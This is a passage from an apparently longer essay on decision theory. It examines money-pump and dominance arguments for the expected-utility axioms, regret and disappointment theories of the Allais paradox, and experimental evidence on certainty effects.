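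### Whether completing one's preferences is an improvement

Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument for completeness in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most, so the pair will never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

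Suppose offers arrive at random. John agrees to stop blocking swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees to stop blocking swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They can use a lottery to decide whether each promise takes effect, with odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

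This shows that refusing every trade one doesn't positively prefer can be wasteful. But John and David improve their overall chances because they start to plan, and an agent can plan without first ranking every option. The authors acknowledge that, in their model, the two look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal answer. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from her current position and discards any that were worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this rule prevents her from ending up with a dominated plan when there is no uncertainty. The result also holds for uncertain events if their probabilities don't depend on what she plans to do afterwards, and a form of backward induction removes that restriction.

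Petersen also considers whether the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely does all the narrowing at the start. That may be right, but someone who knew only the mule's preferences could not have predicted which way it would go, and the general claim was meant to let us make such predictions.

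A more recent case for completeness relies on Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose the owner of the egg has two utility functions. The egg scores 10 on one and 0 on the other, the album scores 0 and 10, and a painting scores 6 on both. She doesn't prefer the painting to the egg or to the album, because each scores higher than the painting on one of the functions. But a coin toss between the egg and the album averages 5 on both, so she prefers the painting to the coin toss, which violates Negative Dominance.

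*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that the principle conflicts with independence whenever an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines the principle with other weak assumptions to argue against several kinds of incompleteness, but acknowledges that one could give up the principle instead. The principle is attractive, but violating it need not lead to a loss. If a dealer offers her the painting for a dollar before the toss and for free afterwards, she can plan to take it for free, whichever way the coin lands.

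### The search for a true theorem

*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) gives a counterexample to the general claim in which the agent has complete preferences. A player can refuse to play a game or name a whole number. She loses if she names a secret number and wins if she names any other. She prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing.

Refusing is not dominated, because any number she names might be the secret one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility either. Let winning be worth g more to her than refusing, and losing l less. If number k has probability pₖ of being the secret number, naming it is better than refusing whenever

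(1 − pₖ)g > pₖl.

There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so some of the probabilities must be small enough to satisfy this inequality. An expected utility maximiser will therefore play, however bad losing is.

The example needs infinitely many possibilities. The essay uses Wald's theorem to derive a positive result for games with a single decision. Its author did not know whether the claim holds for longer games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

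Wentworth and Lorell took a more modest approach in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setting, each action leads to a known next state and the agent cares only about the final one. Because the setting involves no chance, the theorem doesn't establish how the agent should rank gambles. A commenter also objected that such theorems show only that we can describe an agent as a maximiser, which is much weaker than showing that it pursues goals in a worrying way.

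### How strong the argument is for each axiom

The dominance argument is strongest against cyclic preferences. Suppose Omohundro's traveller is in Oakland, and she prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Oakland. A dealer tells her about three offers, each made only if she declines the one before. The first is to pay $1 to stay in Oakland and hear no more offers, the second is to move to San Francisco for free, and the third is to move to San Jose for free. She knows she would accept the third offer, so she would accept the second to end up in San Francisco rather than San Jose. Because she prefers Oakland to San Francisco even after paying $1, she accepts the first offer, although she could have stayed for free by declining all three. To avoid the loss by being resolute, she would have to turn down San Jose when she wanted to go there.

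Gustafsson can extend this to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. If A is made slightly worse, she should prefer C to it, and if the change is small enough, she will still prefer the worsened A to B, so her preferences form a cycle. The extension fails if she has a preferential gap between A and C rather than indifference, because making A slightly worse need not lead her to prefer C.

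An agent with such a gap can still behave oddly. Suppose that choosing C would lead to later offers to trade up to B and then to A, for a penny each. She would foresee ending up with A minus two pence, so she would pay a penny to have A at once. Without the later offers, she might choose C. Thornley is inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but it isn't dominated. The argument for full transitivity is therefore no stronger than the argument for completeness.

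The argument for independence is strong against Allais preferences if we accept separability. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, but the arguments need that assumption only to establish the axioms in full. The money pumps against circular preferences and the Allais choices work without it. Someone with Allais preferences therefore can't defend them by pointing out that not every agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility. She has definite preferences at each step, and Thornley's policy can't help her unless she acts against one of them.

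The argument for completeness is weak, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies just by remembering what she has turned down. Complete preferences may have other advantages, such as saving her the effort of keeping track of past offers, but these are matters of convenience.

Strictly speaking, no dominance argument supports continuity. A man who violates continuity by refusing any risk of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying, and the same sum to remove a chance a trillion times smaller. This may be fanatical, but he gets something he wants for his money. Gustafsson calls his own argument for continuity only "almost" a money pump. It also needs the principle that one shouldn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances, which he admits may be less plausible than the principle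 that one shouldn't pay for what one could have kept for free.

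## Counting the feelings of deciding as part of the outcome

Every argument against Allais preferences so far has relied on the assumption that two outcomes are the same if they pay the same amount. An Allais chooser may disagree, because getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels much worse to her than getting nothing when she would probably have lost anyway. If that feeling is part of the outcome, the algebra used against her assigned a single utility, u₀, to two different outcomes, and she may not have violated independence.

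People like certainty because it lets them make plans, spares them a frightening wait, and protects them from regret afterwards. These reasons don't all bear on the theory in the same way.

### Certainty as a help in planning

Yudkowsky accepts in the Arbital essay that certainty has practical value, because people who know what is coming can prepare for it. In a comment on *Allais Malaise*, a follow-up to his earlier posts, he gives the example of someone who is sure to receive $24,000 in five years. She can borrow $18,000 today at 6% interest, and the prize will just about cover what she owes.

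Expected utility theory can handle this without any change. Suppose the Allais prizes pay out in a year, and the agent has her eye on a house that someone else will have bought by then. Let $1 million be worth 100 units of utility to her and $5 million 120. Signing a contract for the house today adds 10 units if she wins a prize, but costs her 90 if she wins nothing and has to break the contract. If her chance of winning is p, signing is worth

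10p − 90(1 − p)

She therefore signs only if her chance is above 90%. Each percentage point above that adds one unit, so signing is worth 8 units at 98%, 9 at 99% and 10 at 100%.

With the house included, 1A is worth 110 and 1B is worth 108, while 2A is worth 50 and 2B is worth 54. The million in 1A comes with a house and the million in 2A doesn't, so she maximises expected utility by taking 1A and 2B, even though no utility function over money can explain both choices.

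Going from 99% to 100% confidence adds as much value as going from 98% to 99%. If she had many possible plans, some needing more confidence than others, the value of confidence would rise along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky makes the same point against people who use planning to justify a sudden jump in that value at certainty.

Where there is nothing to plan, the last percentage point is worth the same as any other. *Allais Malaise* describes someone dying of thirst who can buy a drink from a machine that always works or, for 15 cents less, from one that works 99% of the time. She should pay the extra 15 cents, but she should also pay it to raise her chance from 74% to 75%. (A commenter pointed out that the 15 cents matters only if she survives, so it costs her slightly less in the second case.)

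In his comment, Yudkowsky calls planning by far the strongest argument he can think of for the Allais choices. But planning takes time, and the agent in the two-penny game has only one minute. People answering a questionnaire about hypothetical millions also have no contract to sign.

### Fear and hope during the wait

Yudkowsky also grants that people feel happy or afraid about probabilities, and that these feelings are worth something. But he says in the Arbital essay that they do not fit the expected utility formalism. In the formula, a probability only multiplies a utility, so doubling the chance of an outcome doubles its contribution. If a probability also frightens the agent, it affects her in a way the formula leaves out.

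This is true as long as outcomes are sums of money. But a week of fear is an event in someone's life, just as a week of toothache is. The probability causes the fear, but she dislikes the fear itself, and the description of an outcome can include it.

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed this idea in 2001 under the name psychological expected utility. In their theory, a gamble puts the agent in one state of mind while she waits for the result, and the result puts her in another. She maximises the expected utility of these states of mind.

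Take the agent with utilities of 100 and 120 again, but without the house. Suppose that waiting for the result of 1B would cause her dread that lowers her utility by 10, because she would have so much to lose. Then she prefers 1A, at 100, to 1B, at 98. In the second pair she expects to feel equally resigned whichever gamble she takes, so she prefers 2B, at 54, to 2A, at 50. Her preferences over money violate independence, but an expected utility function fits her preferences over money and dread together.

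This approach has a technical difficulty, which Megiddo (2011) runs into while defending a version of it in *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*. If feelings depend on chances, the description of an outcome has to include its probability. One outcome might be "a million dollars, having been sure of it". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the agent to rank a gamble that gives her a 10% chance of this outcome, but no such gamble could exist. Megiddo notes that if the axioms cover only possible gambles, more than one utility function may fit her preferences. The method that put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff might then give no definite answer.

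Some of the missing gambles make sense if the draw happens before she feels anything. For example, someone could toss a coin while she is asleep to decide whether she wakes up to a certain million or to a 90% chance of $5 million. How she ranks such arrangements would help show how much the fear matters to her. Yudkowsky is right that no utility function over money can represent the fear, and that including it in the outcomes strains the theory, but the theory never required outcomes to be sums of money.

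### Regret and disappointment after the result

A person can also feel differently about the same amount of money depending on how she ended up with it. In an example of Megiddo's, a player can walk away with nothing or have a coin tossed out of her sight. After the toss, she can bet on heads, to win or lose $100, or still walk away with nothing. She never learns what would have happened if she leaves before the toss, but if she leaves after it, she will be relieved to hear that the coin landed tails and will regret her choice if it landed heads.

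David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), suggested that expected utility theory appears to fail because money alone does not describe the outcome. Someone who learns that another option would have been better may feel this as a loss, and she may be willing to give up money to avoid it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a formula of Bell's:

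u = x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y))

Here x is what the agent receives, y is what the other gamble would have paid, and λ measures how sensitive she is to the difference. If x and y are equal, she feels neither satisfaction nor regret. If x is larger, she feels a satisfaction that is never worth more than a dollar. If y is larger, she feels regret, which grows quickly with the difference.

Koch and colleagues apply the formula to Kahneman and Tversky's two pairs of gambles, where most people take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 but switch to the $4,000 when both chances are divided by four. They find that the formula produces this pattern when λ is at least 0.003. A slightly smaller value, 0.0024, also works and gives less extreme numbers. Suppose each gamble has its own draw, so that either can win without the other.

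| Gamble | Average payout | Score with regret |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 2,992 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 2,933 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | −1,465 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 533 |

In the first pair, the $4,000 gamble pays $200 more on average. But it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had $3,000, which feels as bad as losing $1,338. That more than cancels the $200. In the second pair, she may regret either choice, and missing the larger prize hurts more.

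The exact numbers are hard to believe, because the exponential curve is so steep that missing $4,000 would feel as bad as losing $14,764. But a much gentler curve could produce the same choices, since regret only has to outweigh a $200 advantage in the first pair without reversing the choice in the second.

Independence is not violated, because the two pairs are no longer related in the way the axiom requires. In terms of money, the second pair is the first with a three-quarters chance of nothing mixed into both gambles. Over the richer outcomes, Koch and colleagues show that the first pair makes up only one sixteenth of the second. The rest includes cases where the $4,000 gamble would win and the $3,000 gamble would lose. In those cases, someone who chose the $4,000 gamble has the money and is pleased with her choice, while someone who chose the $3,000 gamble has nothing and regrets it.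 The two gambles are therefore mixed with different things, so independence does not constrain how she should rank them.

Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over these richer outcomes satisfy the four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to longer descriptions of outcomes, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the shorter ones.

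Bell published a theory of disappointment in 1985. Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what one had expected, so it can arise when there was no other option. Suppose a gamble gives a chance p of a prize worth x and otherwise a prize worth y, where x is larger. In a simple version of the theory, it scores

y + (x − y)[p − kp(1 − p)]

where k is how much more it hurts to fall short of the average than it pleases to exceed it by the same amount. If k is 1, the expression in square brackets equals p², which is exactly the weight that Rhoda uses. Nobody could therefore tell from her choices among gambles with two prizes whether Rhoda has an unusual attitude to risk or merely hates being disappointed. With three or more prizes, the two rules can lead to different choices.

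### What the two pennies buy

If only money counts, leaving Yudkowsky's switch at A dominates paying a penny to move it and another to move it back. It may not dominate if the feelings of deciding count too.

An agent who hates regret would not pay the first penny. If the coin lands heads, both positions of the switch pay nothing, so she has nothing to regret. She prefers A on tails, so she also prefers A before the flip. The $3,000 and $4,000 gambles work the same way if a single draw gives her a one-in-four chance of playing the first pair. The two gambles then score 748 and 733, a quarter of what they scored before, and she chooses the $3,000. She reverses her preference only if the gambles have separate draws.

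The house buyer also leaves the switch at A. She can wait for the coin to land before she signs, so A is worth half of 110, or 55, and B is worth half of 108, or 54. The agent who would dread waiting for the result of 1B also leaves the switch at A if her dread would begin only after tails. For her, A is worth 50 and B 49. In each case, flipping a coin and then choosing on tails is a different problem from picking 2A or 2B outright, and an agent who foresees her feelings or plans takes the difference into account.

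Suppose an agent pays both pennies anyway and says that each bought her a feeling. The second penny bought security after the coin landed tails, but she could have had that for free by leaving the switch alone. Only the first penny could have bought something extra, a minute of hoping for $5 million. If she enjoyed that minute, her strategy is not dominated, because it left her better off in a respect she cares about.

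But she could enjoy the hope only if she failed to look ahead. If she knows that she will switch back on tails, she has no chance of $5 million to hope for. She might instead enjoy the relief of escaping a risk, as people do on a roller coaster. That would be a good reason to pay, though it has little to do with a taste for certainty.

Counting feelings as part of the outcome better defends the agent who pays Gustafsson's dealer a dollar to withhold a later offer of a certain million. If she declined to pay and then kept 1B, she might end up with nothing after turning down a certain million. If she pays, she may still end up with nothing, knowing that she gave up the chance of the million, but she gave it up before the coin landed, when the million was far from certain. Many people would find that easier to live with. If she is one of them, declining both offers no longer dominates paying,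 because it exposes her to a regret that paying helps her avoid.

### When redescription explains too much

People can use the same method to justify choices that look terrible. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette and can choose between a gun with a one-in-six chance of killing him and one with a one-in-seven chance. Suppose he values surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed him at one unit, and surviving with the second when the first would have killed him at half a unit. If the guns are independent, the first is worth 5/42 to him and the second 3/42, so he picks the more dangerous gun.

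His preferences satisfy all four axioms over the richer outcomes, but the gun he rejects stochastically dominates the gun he picks in terms of survival. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities can be reasonable in other cases. A judge facing the same probabilities might release a defendant instead of imposing bail, even though bail slightly lowers the overall chance of a new arrest. Bail would also cause some arrests, and the judge may think it worse to cause an arrest than to fail to prevent one. This is a sensible defence of the judge, but it depends on what the judge has reason to care about, which the axioms do not determine.

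Redescription can also hide preference cycles. Koch and colleagues give an example with three dice. The first has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7, with each number equally likely. The first die beats the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. Someone who cares only about beating the alternative therefore prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

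On the richer description she is consistent, because "the first die, chosen over the second" and "the first die, passed over for the third" are different outcomes. Yet if she paid a penny for each swap, she could end up with the die she started with and three pennies fewer. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden show that under a generalised version of their theory, someone with cyclic preferences would not keep swapping forever or lose all her money. This is somewhat reassuring, but she could still lose some money for nothing.

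If every difference in what someone turned down can create a new outcome, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity or independence, so the theory rules nothing out. Omohundro's traveller could say that being in San Francisco after rejecting one city is a different outcome from being there after rejecting another. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint in *Allais Malaise*. If what someone values most is feeling good about her decision, any decision that feels good is right, and that might include going round in circles.

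A commenter objected that wanting something other than money doesn't make every choice acceptable, just as someone who plays checkers instead of chess still has to follow rules. This is right, so we need a way to tell which differences between outcomes count.

### Differences it is rational to care about

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed the rule that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

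Maurice's preferences are not cyclic if staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Broome's rule counts these as different outcomes if it is rational to care about the cowardice of refusing the mountains, and otherwise as the same outcome, which leaves his preferences cyclic.

Gustafsson uses a similar rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, under which outcomes count as the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This rule lets him dismiss an agent who wants to keep to a plan for its own sake.

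Rules of this kind keep the axioms from being empty, but they limit the money-pump argument, which was appealing because it let us judge the agent by her own preferences alone. Now we need a view about which preferences are reasonable before we can tell whether she has violated an axiom, and an Allais chooser who disagrees with that view has no reason to accept that she has violated one.

Both rules should nonetheless allow her to count a feeling that she will really have. Even if regretting a lost million is irrational, the regret will be unpleasant, and it is rational to prefer a pleasant evening to an unpleasant one. Someone who is afraid of harmless spiders has the same kind of reason to avoid them. That person might be better off without the fear, but avoiding spiders isn't a mistake while the fear lasts.

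### Buchak's dilemma

Buchak doubts that redescription can cover every agent who cares about risk. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like and give them any utilities, we can fit an agent's choices with almost any utilities and any probabilities. For example, we could halve the probability we say she gives some event and double the utility of what happens in it, and the event's contribution to expected utility would stay the same. Buchak argues that if we restrict the descriptions enough to prevent this, we can't find consistent utilities for someone like Rhoda.

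An obvious way to turn Rhoda into an expected utility maximiser can give the same outcome two different utilities, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. The method treats "this prize, in this gamble" as a separate outcome and multiplies its utility by the weight she gives it divided by its probability. Suppose a gamble has four outcomes with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%. The two middle outcomes tie, so we can list either first. The multiplier for the 20% outcome is 1.2 if we list it first and 1 if we list it second.

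Pettigrew gets around this by grouping tied outcomes before working out the multiplier, so both middle outcomes are multiplied by 1.1. Buchak calls this ingenious, but the resulting numbers are strange.

| | Worst outcome | Two middle outcomes | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda's utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pettigrew's utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Rhoda's utility, lowered by 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
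| Pettigrew's utility, recalculated | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best outcome ranks last in Pettigrew's first row of numbers, although Rhoda would rather have it for certain than any of the others. Subtracting 5 from all her utilities should change nothing, yet the best outcome then ranks first. Buchak concludes that Pettigrew's utilities combine how much Rhoda values a prize with how much weight she gives to its place in the gamble, and so don't correspond to anything recognisable in her preferences.

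These numbers are labels that a theorist worked out from Rhoda's choices. When she wins the best prize, nothing happens to her that makes it worth 2.4 instead of 6. But a felt emotion happens at a particular time, whether or not anyone needs it for a theory. She can report it, and she can mispredict how bad it will be.

The difference also shows in what people choose. An agent who avoids regret will care whether the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles are settled by the same draw, since that affects how often she will see the prize she rejected. Rhoda doesn't care, because she looks only at the chances of each prize. If someone takes the $4,000 gamble when the draws are separate and the $3,000 gamble when they are shared, she is behaving as regret theory predicts, which gives us some evidence of regret beyond the choices it was meant to explain.

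Other people will keep their Allais preferences even when no feelings are at stake. Suppose a trustee is choosing between the gambles for a child who will never learn about the choice. The child won't feel any dread or regret, and the trustee's own discomfort is a poor reason to prefer one gamble for her. If he still takes 1A and 2B, he can't defend those choices by describing the outcomes more fully. He has to argue, as Buchak does, that it is reasonable to give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes.

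## What a feeling of certainty costs at small and large stakes

An Allais chooser who really will feel safer with a certain million can count that feeling as part of what she gets. Yudkowsky agrees in the Arbital essay that it isn't "mathematically improper" to value the emotions we have while deciding. But he points out that someone who takes 1A purely for the comfort is treating a minute of her own feelings as worth more than a good chance of another $4 million. He thinks putting her feelings first could well be right when she is buying a stuffed animal, but is less likely to be right when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

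The charge is now bad judgement instead of inconsistency, so it depends on amounts. A feeling can be real and still cost too much.

### What the feeling has to be worth

Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0 to the chooser, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth v. Suppose also that feelings of certainty don't affect her choice between 2A and 2B, since she may well get nothing either way. Then, since she chooses 2B, 0.45v must be more than 0.5, so v is more than 10/9.

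In the first pair, 1B is worth 0.9v, and 1A is worth 1 plus whatever the feeling is worth. If she takes 1A for the feeling alone, it must be worth at least

0.9v − 1.

| Value of $5 million (v) | Least the comfort must be worth | Least the regret must cost, if she feels it only after losing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 |

The value of $5 million to her is v times the value of the first million. If v is 1.2, the comfort of certainty has to be as good to her as an 8% chance of $1 million would be if she would otherwise get nothing. If v is 2, it has to be as good as an 80% chance. She can estimate v by comparing gambles in which nothing is certain. For example, if a 25% chance of $5 million seems exactly as good to her as a 50% chance of $1 million, v is 2.

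The last column is for someone who wants to avoid regret. She would feel the regret only if she took 1B and lost, which happens one time in ten, so the regret has to be ten times as large. Regret can last for years, so 0.8 is possible. But if v is 2, losing would have to feel eight times as bad as the first million is good, and few people can believe they would feel that way.

The loss falls to zero as v approaches 10/9, so a chooser who finds the two gambles almost equally good loses very little by following her feelings.

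### Whether the feeling grows with the stakes

Suppose that the feeling of certainty is worth a fixed $7 to her and that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. She can have a sure prize of s dollars or a 90% chance of 5s. The gamble pays 4.5s on average, so taking the sure prize costs her 3.5s on average, and the feeling justifies it only while s is under $2. She can reasonably take a certain $1, which means giving up $3.50 on average, but taking a certain $1,000 would mean giving up $3,500 on average for a feeling worth $7.

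This assumes that the feeling stays the same size, which looks wrong, because most people would be more upset to miss a million dollars than to miss one. If the comfort were always worth 3.5 times the sure prize, she could justify taking the sure prize at any stakes.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* observed that if people make the Allais choices however large the prizes are, the value of certainty must have no upper limit, and asked whether anyone would give their life to be certain how a coin had landed. This slightly overstates the problem, because the value of money may level off, and the feeling of certainty would then not have to be worth ever more. Still, anyone who defends the choices by appealing to that feeling needs it to be worth a substantial fraction of the prize, even when the prize is life-changing.

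### Allais experiments with small and large prizes

If the comfort of certainty had a fixed value, people should make the Allais choices often when little money is at stake and rarely when a lot is. Experiments with imaginary prizes suggest that these choices are instead more common when the stakes are large.

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments on the classic 100-ticket version of the paradox. The data include a study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who gave the choices to a representative sample of the Dutch population and to a smaller group of students. The top prize was either about $5.7 million or about $28 in 2010 dollars, and the middle prize was always a fifth of that.

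| Group | Top prize | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | $5.7 million, imaginary | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| General population | $28, imaginary | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| General population | $28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Students | $5.7 million, imaginary | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Students | $28, imaginary | 5.1% | 0% |
| Students | $28, real | 6.8% | 1.4% |

The reverse pattern, in which people gamble in the first pair and play safe in the second, also violates independence. A taste for certainty can't explain it, so its frequency is a rough estimate of how many people were confused or careless. The reverse pattern is more common when the stakes are imaginary millions, but the gap between the two patterns still widens, from about 10 percentage points to 18 in the general population.

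Whatever drives these choices seems to grow with the stakes. However, people who imagine turning down a million have to predict how they would feel, and they may be wrong. Real prizes would be a better test, but experimenters can't afford large ones. The largest real prize in the data was about $1,700. In that experiment, 23.2% of the 99 people playing for real money showed the Allais pattern and 13.1% showed the reverse. Among the 54 people who only imagined the same prizes, 31.5% showed the Allais pattern and 7.4% the reverse.

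Blavatskyy and colleagues also estimate the effect of prize size while allowing for other differences between experiments. When the top prize is ten times larger, the Allais pattern is roughly 11 percentage points more common if prizes are real, and roughly 4 points more common if they are hypothetical.

The gambles with chances of 90% and 45% are of a different type, which economists call common-ratio problems because the second pair divides every chance of winning in the first by the same number. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found the usual reversal in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no systematic reversal in 43 and the opposite one in 15. The classic version produced the usual reversal in 38 of 81 designs. Larger imaginary prizes again made the common-ratio reversal more frequent, but larger real prizes made it less frequent, by about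 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase, although this estimate is imprecise. Half of the real prizes were $34 or less, so neither study can show how people would choose with a real million at stake.

### Whether the experiments measure a feeling at all

People's choices depend on the wording of the question as well as the money at stake. The economist John Conlisk presented the same hypothetical gambles for millions to two groups, one of which saw plain lists of chances and the other lotteries that unfold in three steps. With the plain lists, 43.6% of people showed the Allais pattern and 6.8% the reverse. With the three steps, 10.8% showed the Allais pattern and 17.0% the reverse. If people disliked uncertainty enough to pay a large part of a million to avoid it, the description should not sway them so easily.

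Mistakes can also produce the Allais pattern. Suppose a woman who maximises expected utility slightly prefers the safer gamble in both pairs. The chances of winning are lower in the second pair, which makes its two gambles closer in expected utility, so she is more likely to choose wrongly there. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time in the first pair and 25% of the time in the second, she will show the Allais pattern 22.5% of the time and the reverse only 7.5% of the time, even though she doesn't care about certainty.

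McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and they found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased. They propose a stricter test that uses choices, and prove that it is unbiased under common models of how people make mistakes. With this test, they find that the effect remains widespread in existing data.

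The effect, if real, may come from a dislike of getting nothing rather than a love of certainty, as Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) suggest. In the Allais gambles, the certain option is also the only one that rules out getting nothing, so both explanations predict the same choice. Their predictions differ for a gamble that always pays something but in varying amounts. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and his co-authors found support for an aversion to nothing and little or no evidence of a preference for certainty. A small guaranteed payment could satisfy someone with this aversion, and might cost much less than insisting on a certain million.

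### Choosing for other people

The comfort of certainty is harder to justify when someone else bears the consequences. In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky replaces the $24,000 in his earlier example with 24,000 lives. Suppose 27,000 people are in danger. A rescuer can save 24,000 of them for certain, or take a 33 in 34 chance of saving everyone. The gamble saves about 26,200 people on average, about 2,200 more than the rescuer would save by choosing certainty for her own peace of mind.

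The certain rescue doesn't give anyone else peace of mind either, because only the rescuer knows how many people will survive, and nobody knows who they will be. If chance decides which 24,000 she saves, each person has an 89% chance of surviving under the certain rescue and a 97% chance under the gamble.

Joe Carlsmith discusses a much harder case in *On expected utility, part 2*. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving all of them. The gamble will almost certainly save nobody, but Carlsmith thinks she should take it anyway, and he gives three arguments.

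He begins by breaking the small chance into larger ones. Suppose she is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin flip that saves either twice as many or none. Seven such flips in a row turn saving one person for certain into a 0.8% chance of saving 128, and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that.

Next, suppose the gamble saves everyone if she draws ball 1 from an urn of 100. It makes no difference to Bob whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, because the two are equally likely. If she reassigns 990 people in this way, ten to each of the other 99 balls, she will save ten people whichever ball she draws, which is better than saving one.

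Neither argument would persuade Rhoda, who squares the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. She would decline the first coin flip, because she values a half chance of saving two people only half as much as saving one for certain. She would also deny that moving Bob leaves the gamble equally good, since the move makes the results less spread out.

Carlsmith's last argument is harder for Rhoda to answer. The certain rescue gives each person a 0.1% chance of living, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance. All thousand people therefore want her to gamble, whatever their attitude to risk, because each has only one thing to win and anyone who respects stochastic dominance will want the larger chance of winning it. If Rhoda scores the options by the number of lives saved, she gives the certain rescue 1 and the gamble 0.1, and overrules everyone she is trying to help, including anyone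 who shares her caution.

A rescuer could defend her choice by saying that she cares about how many people survive, not about each person's chances. But a rescuer who only wants to feel that she has saved somebody can't give even that defense.

If the rescuer knows whom she would save, that person will prefer the certain rescue and the other 999 will still prefer the gamble. Carlsmith doubts that this should matter. If it did, everyone should be willing to pay beforehand to keep the rescuer from finding out who that person is, much as the Allais chooser pays to avoid learning how the coin landed.

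One reader of Carlsmith's essay worried that in a real emergency, an estimate of 1% could easily be wrong, while a rescuer who is sure she can save someone usually has solid grounds for it. Doubt about the 1% can be a good reason to save the one person, but it isn't a reason to value certainty itself.

### One choice or a policy

Small payments for comfort can add up. In a comment on *Allais Malaise*, Carl Shulman says that doing the math is well worth a couple of minutes when setting a long-term policy, such as whether to buy expensive store warranties. Suppose a warranty costs $40 and covers a 5% chance of a $300 repair. It costs $25 more than it pays out on average, which may seem a fair price for not worrying about a new television. A household that buys 50 such warranties will spend $2,000 to cover repairs that total $750 on average, with only about a 1% chance that the repairs would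 total more than $2,000.

If each warranty gave the household $25 worth of peace of mind, 50 of them would give it $1,250 worth, and buying them all would break even. The better argument against buying them is that someone who thinks about all 50 appliances together has much less to worry about, because they know roughly what the repairs will cost.

Many of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the Allais choices happen only once. They would take the higher average if they were offered the gambles a million times, but they didn't expect a second chance at a certain million. One commenter on *Zut Allais!* illustrated the point with a drinks machine on a military base. Instead of raising the price, the owner makes the machine deliver a can less often. If a can costs 50 cents and the machine works 80% of the time, soldiers who use it every day pay an average of about 62.5 cents a can. But a thirsty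 visitor with only 50 cents can try only once, and he has a one in five chance of getting nothing.

The visitor has a point, but expected utility theory already accounts for it, because his first drink is worth far more to him than the coins. Another commenter asked why the repeated bets had to be alike. Although nobody faces the same gamble 30 times, most people face 30 different gambles with similar stakes, and the results even out in the same way.

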